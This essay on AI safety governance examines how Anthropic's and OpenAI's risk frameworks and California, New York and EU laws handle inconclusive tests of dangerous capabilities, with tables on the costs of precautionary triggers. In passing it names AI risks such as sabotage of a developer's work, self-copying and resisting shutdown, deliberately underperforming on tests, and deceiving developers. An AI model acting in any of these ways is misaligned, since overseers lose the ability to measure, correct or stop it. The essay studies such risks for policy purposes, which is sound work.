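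In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, the first of the company's higher thresholds. But it admitted that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, which resembles the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

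Under such a trigger, much depends on who decides whether a danger has been ruled out. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made that decision, and the company would bear the burden if they decided that the danger remained. An official who wants to avoid safeguards can no longer use incomplete evidence as an excuse, but he can still claim that the evidence is good enough. Outside reviewers would make that harder.

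### The price of "cannot rule out"

A developer that acts whenever it cannot rule out a danger will restrict some safe models. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that tests identify 4 of these but are inconclusive about the other 6. If the tests clear 60 of the 90 safe models and are inconclusive about the other 30, the developer will restrict those 30. If models later become too advanced for the tests to clear any safe ones, it will restrict all 90.

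| Trigger | State of the tests | Dangerous models without safeguards | Safe models with needless safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger shown | Good | 6 | 0 |
| Danger not ruled out | Good | 0 | 30 |
| Danger shown | Outgrown | 6 | 0 |
| Danger not ruled out | Outgrown | 0 | 90 |

With good tests, the precautionary trigger is better if missing one dangerous model does more than 5 times as much harm as restricting one safe model. With the outgrown tests, that threshold rises to 15 times. Even the higher threshold is easy to meet if the safeguard is a filter that blocks detailed help with weapons and rarely affects anyone else, but it is much less clear that a complete halt to development would meet either one.

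Even narrow filters interfere with some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters may sometimes produce false positives. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would occasionally slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security, and could interrupt people defending computer systems.

That last drawback is serious because attacks on hospitals or power grids are a serious threat too. If a rule kept a capable model from the engineers who protect such systems until its developer had ruled out every misuse, uncertainty would block a response to those attacks. OpenAI's compromise was to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced security abilities first and then expand access for defensive use. A developer that does this still has to weigh the danger of misuse against the danger of leaving defenders without the tool, but it can act without proof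 about either.

A rule that requires safeguards whenever a danger cannot be ruled out is hardest to keep when those safeguards are very expensive or do not exist. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not meet the higher standard, it first had to look for interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it could not train models that were as capable or more capable. This was tolerable at ASL-3, whose safeguards Anthropic could afford. The next level up for AI research required, at a minimum, security against theft by governments. A company that can neither rule out a danger nor build the safeguard has to stop for as long as both problems last, even though the danger may not exist.

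### Anthropic rewrites its policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy instead of defining those higher levels, and gave ambiguous evidence as one of its reasons. Anthropic (2026) wrote that tests often left it unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

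This resembles the paralysis by analysis that delays the regulation of chemicals, except that the object of study keeps changing. Anthropic had still applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution despite the ambiguity, but it complained that uncertain findings did little to persuade other companies and governments to act with it. The announcement also said that the rewrite was needed because politicians had turned against regulation and the highest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which considered the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

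The introduction to the new policy attributes the change to a collective action problem and does not mention ambiguous evidence. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Confirming the danger would not by itself remove this objection to stopping alone, so the change was not simply a case of uncertainty excusing inaction.

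But the new text contains triggers that uncertainty can stall. The table compares the 2025 policy with the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When has a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research? | When Anthropic cannot show that it is well below | When Anthropic determines that it has |
| When must Anthropic hold back a model whose risks it has not contained? | Whenever it cannot provide the safeguards or equivalent interim measures | When it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk |
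| What does missing evidence do? | Adds a duty | Can remove a duty |

Suppose Anthropic develops a model that crosses the new threshold, and its best estimate is that no competitor will match it for a year. The company has only rumours and public test scores to go on, so the evidence is not clear and the commitment to delay does not apply. It would apply if the estimate were confirmed, so the clause fails the five-step test. The uncertainty is about the competitors rather than the danger of the model, much as the court that overturned the asbestos ban was unsure about the substitutes. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clause applies.

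Anthropic has reasonable answers. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It keeps its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, and it promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Lack of evidence cannot stall these reports because they have fixed deadlines, although a report is not a safeguard. Anthropic could address the worry about competitors with a different clause, requiring it to delay unless it had good evidence that a competitor was close. It could then still avoid a pointless pause, but not knowing how close its rivals were would no longer release it from the commitment.

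The new threshold is also hard to measure. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double the rate the company would otherwise expect, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In the policy's example, progress that would normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year would have to multiply it by about 81. If the company estimated a factor of 60 and could be wrong by half in either direction, it could not tell whether progress had doubled. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

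*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it will not keep. It also warns that other developers might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair. A strict trigger protects nobody if the company that set it drops it just before it becomes hard to keep, and a company can always drop a promise it made to itself.

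### Dangers that never reach the test

A trigger works only for dangers on a framework's list, and uncertainty can keep a danger off that list. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI sets thresholds and requires safeguards for a danger only if the danger meets five criteria, one of which is that tests can measure the relevant ability. If OpenAI can't yet measure the ability rigorously, it puts the danger in a second group, for which the main response is more research.

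In 2025 the second group included a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and its ability to copy itself and resist being shut down. If one of these dangers met the other four criteria, OpenAI would track it and set thresholds only if researchers had devised a good test for it. This part of the framework therefore fails the five-step test, no matter how cautious the triggers for tracked dangers are.

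The framework narrows this gap by also requiring safeguards against misbehaving models once they reach High in cybersecurity and the company uses them widely. For models that might deliberately do badly on tests, it suggests assuming a cautious upper limit for their true ability, which is a good way to handle a missing measurement.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had similar gaps. It set no threshold for cyberattacks because the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present", though the company promised to keep assessing the danger. It also left out unusually persuasive AI because the company did not understand this ability well enough. A developer could fill such gaps with modest default safeguards against plausible dangers until somebody works out better ones.

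### What the law requires

Public rules could prevent companies from choosing the weaker trigger, but most are not written to do so. As Anthropic noted when it rewrote its policy, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements.

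The European rules go furthest towards treating missing evidence as a reason to impose duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it is up to the developer to argue that its model is an exception. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, recognises the precautionary principle as particularly important where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to leave a margin for uncertainty in their tests and to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, so they may not proceed if missing evidence prevents that judgment. However, each company defines what is acceptable, so one with lenient criteria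 could clear a model that another would hold back.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Officials can check both figures without knowing whether a model is dangerous, so uncertainty about the danger does not delay the duty to publish a framework. But the law lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, then requires them to follow the framework they publish. A company could therefore comply with the law by following a framework that adds safeguards only after tests have shown a danger. If its tests were inconclusive, it would only have to report them honestly to the public.

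California's duty to report incidents depends more on proven harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, is reportable only if it causes death or injury. If agents broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident would not meet that definition, though the developer might have to report it under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours, rather than California's usual 15 days, to report an incident after determining that one occurred. A short deadline helps little if a company can take months to decide whether an incident occurred. A law could count the deadline from when the company first has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and require developers to state in their frameworks what they will do when a test is inconclusive.
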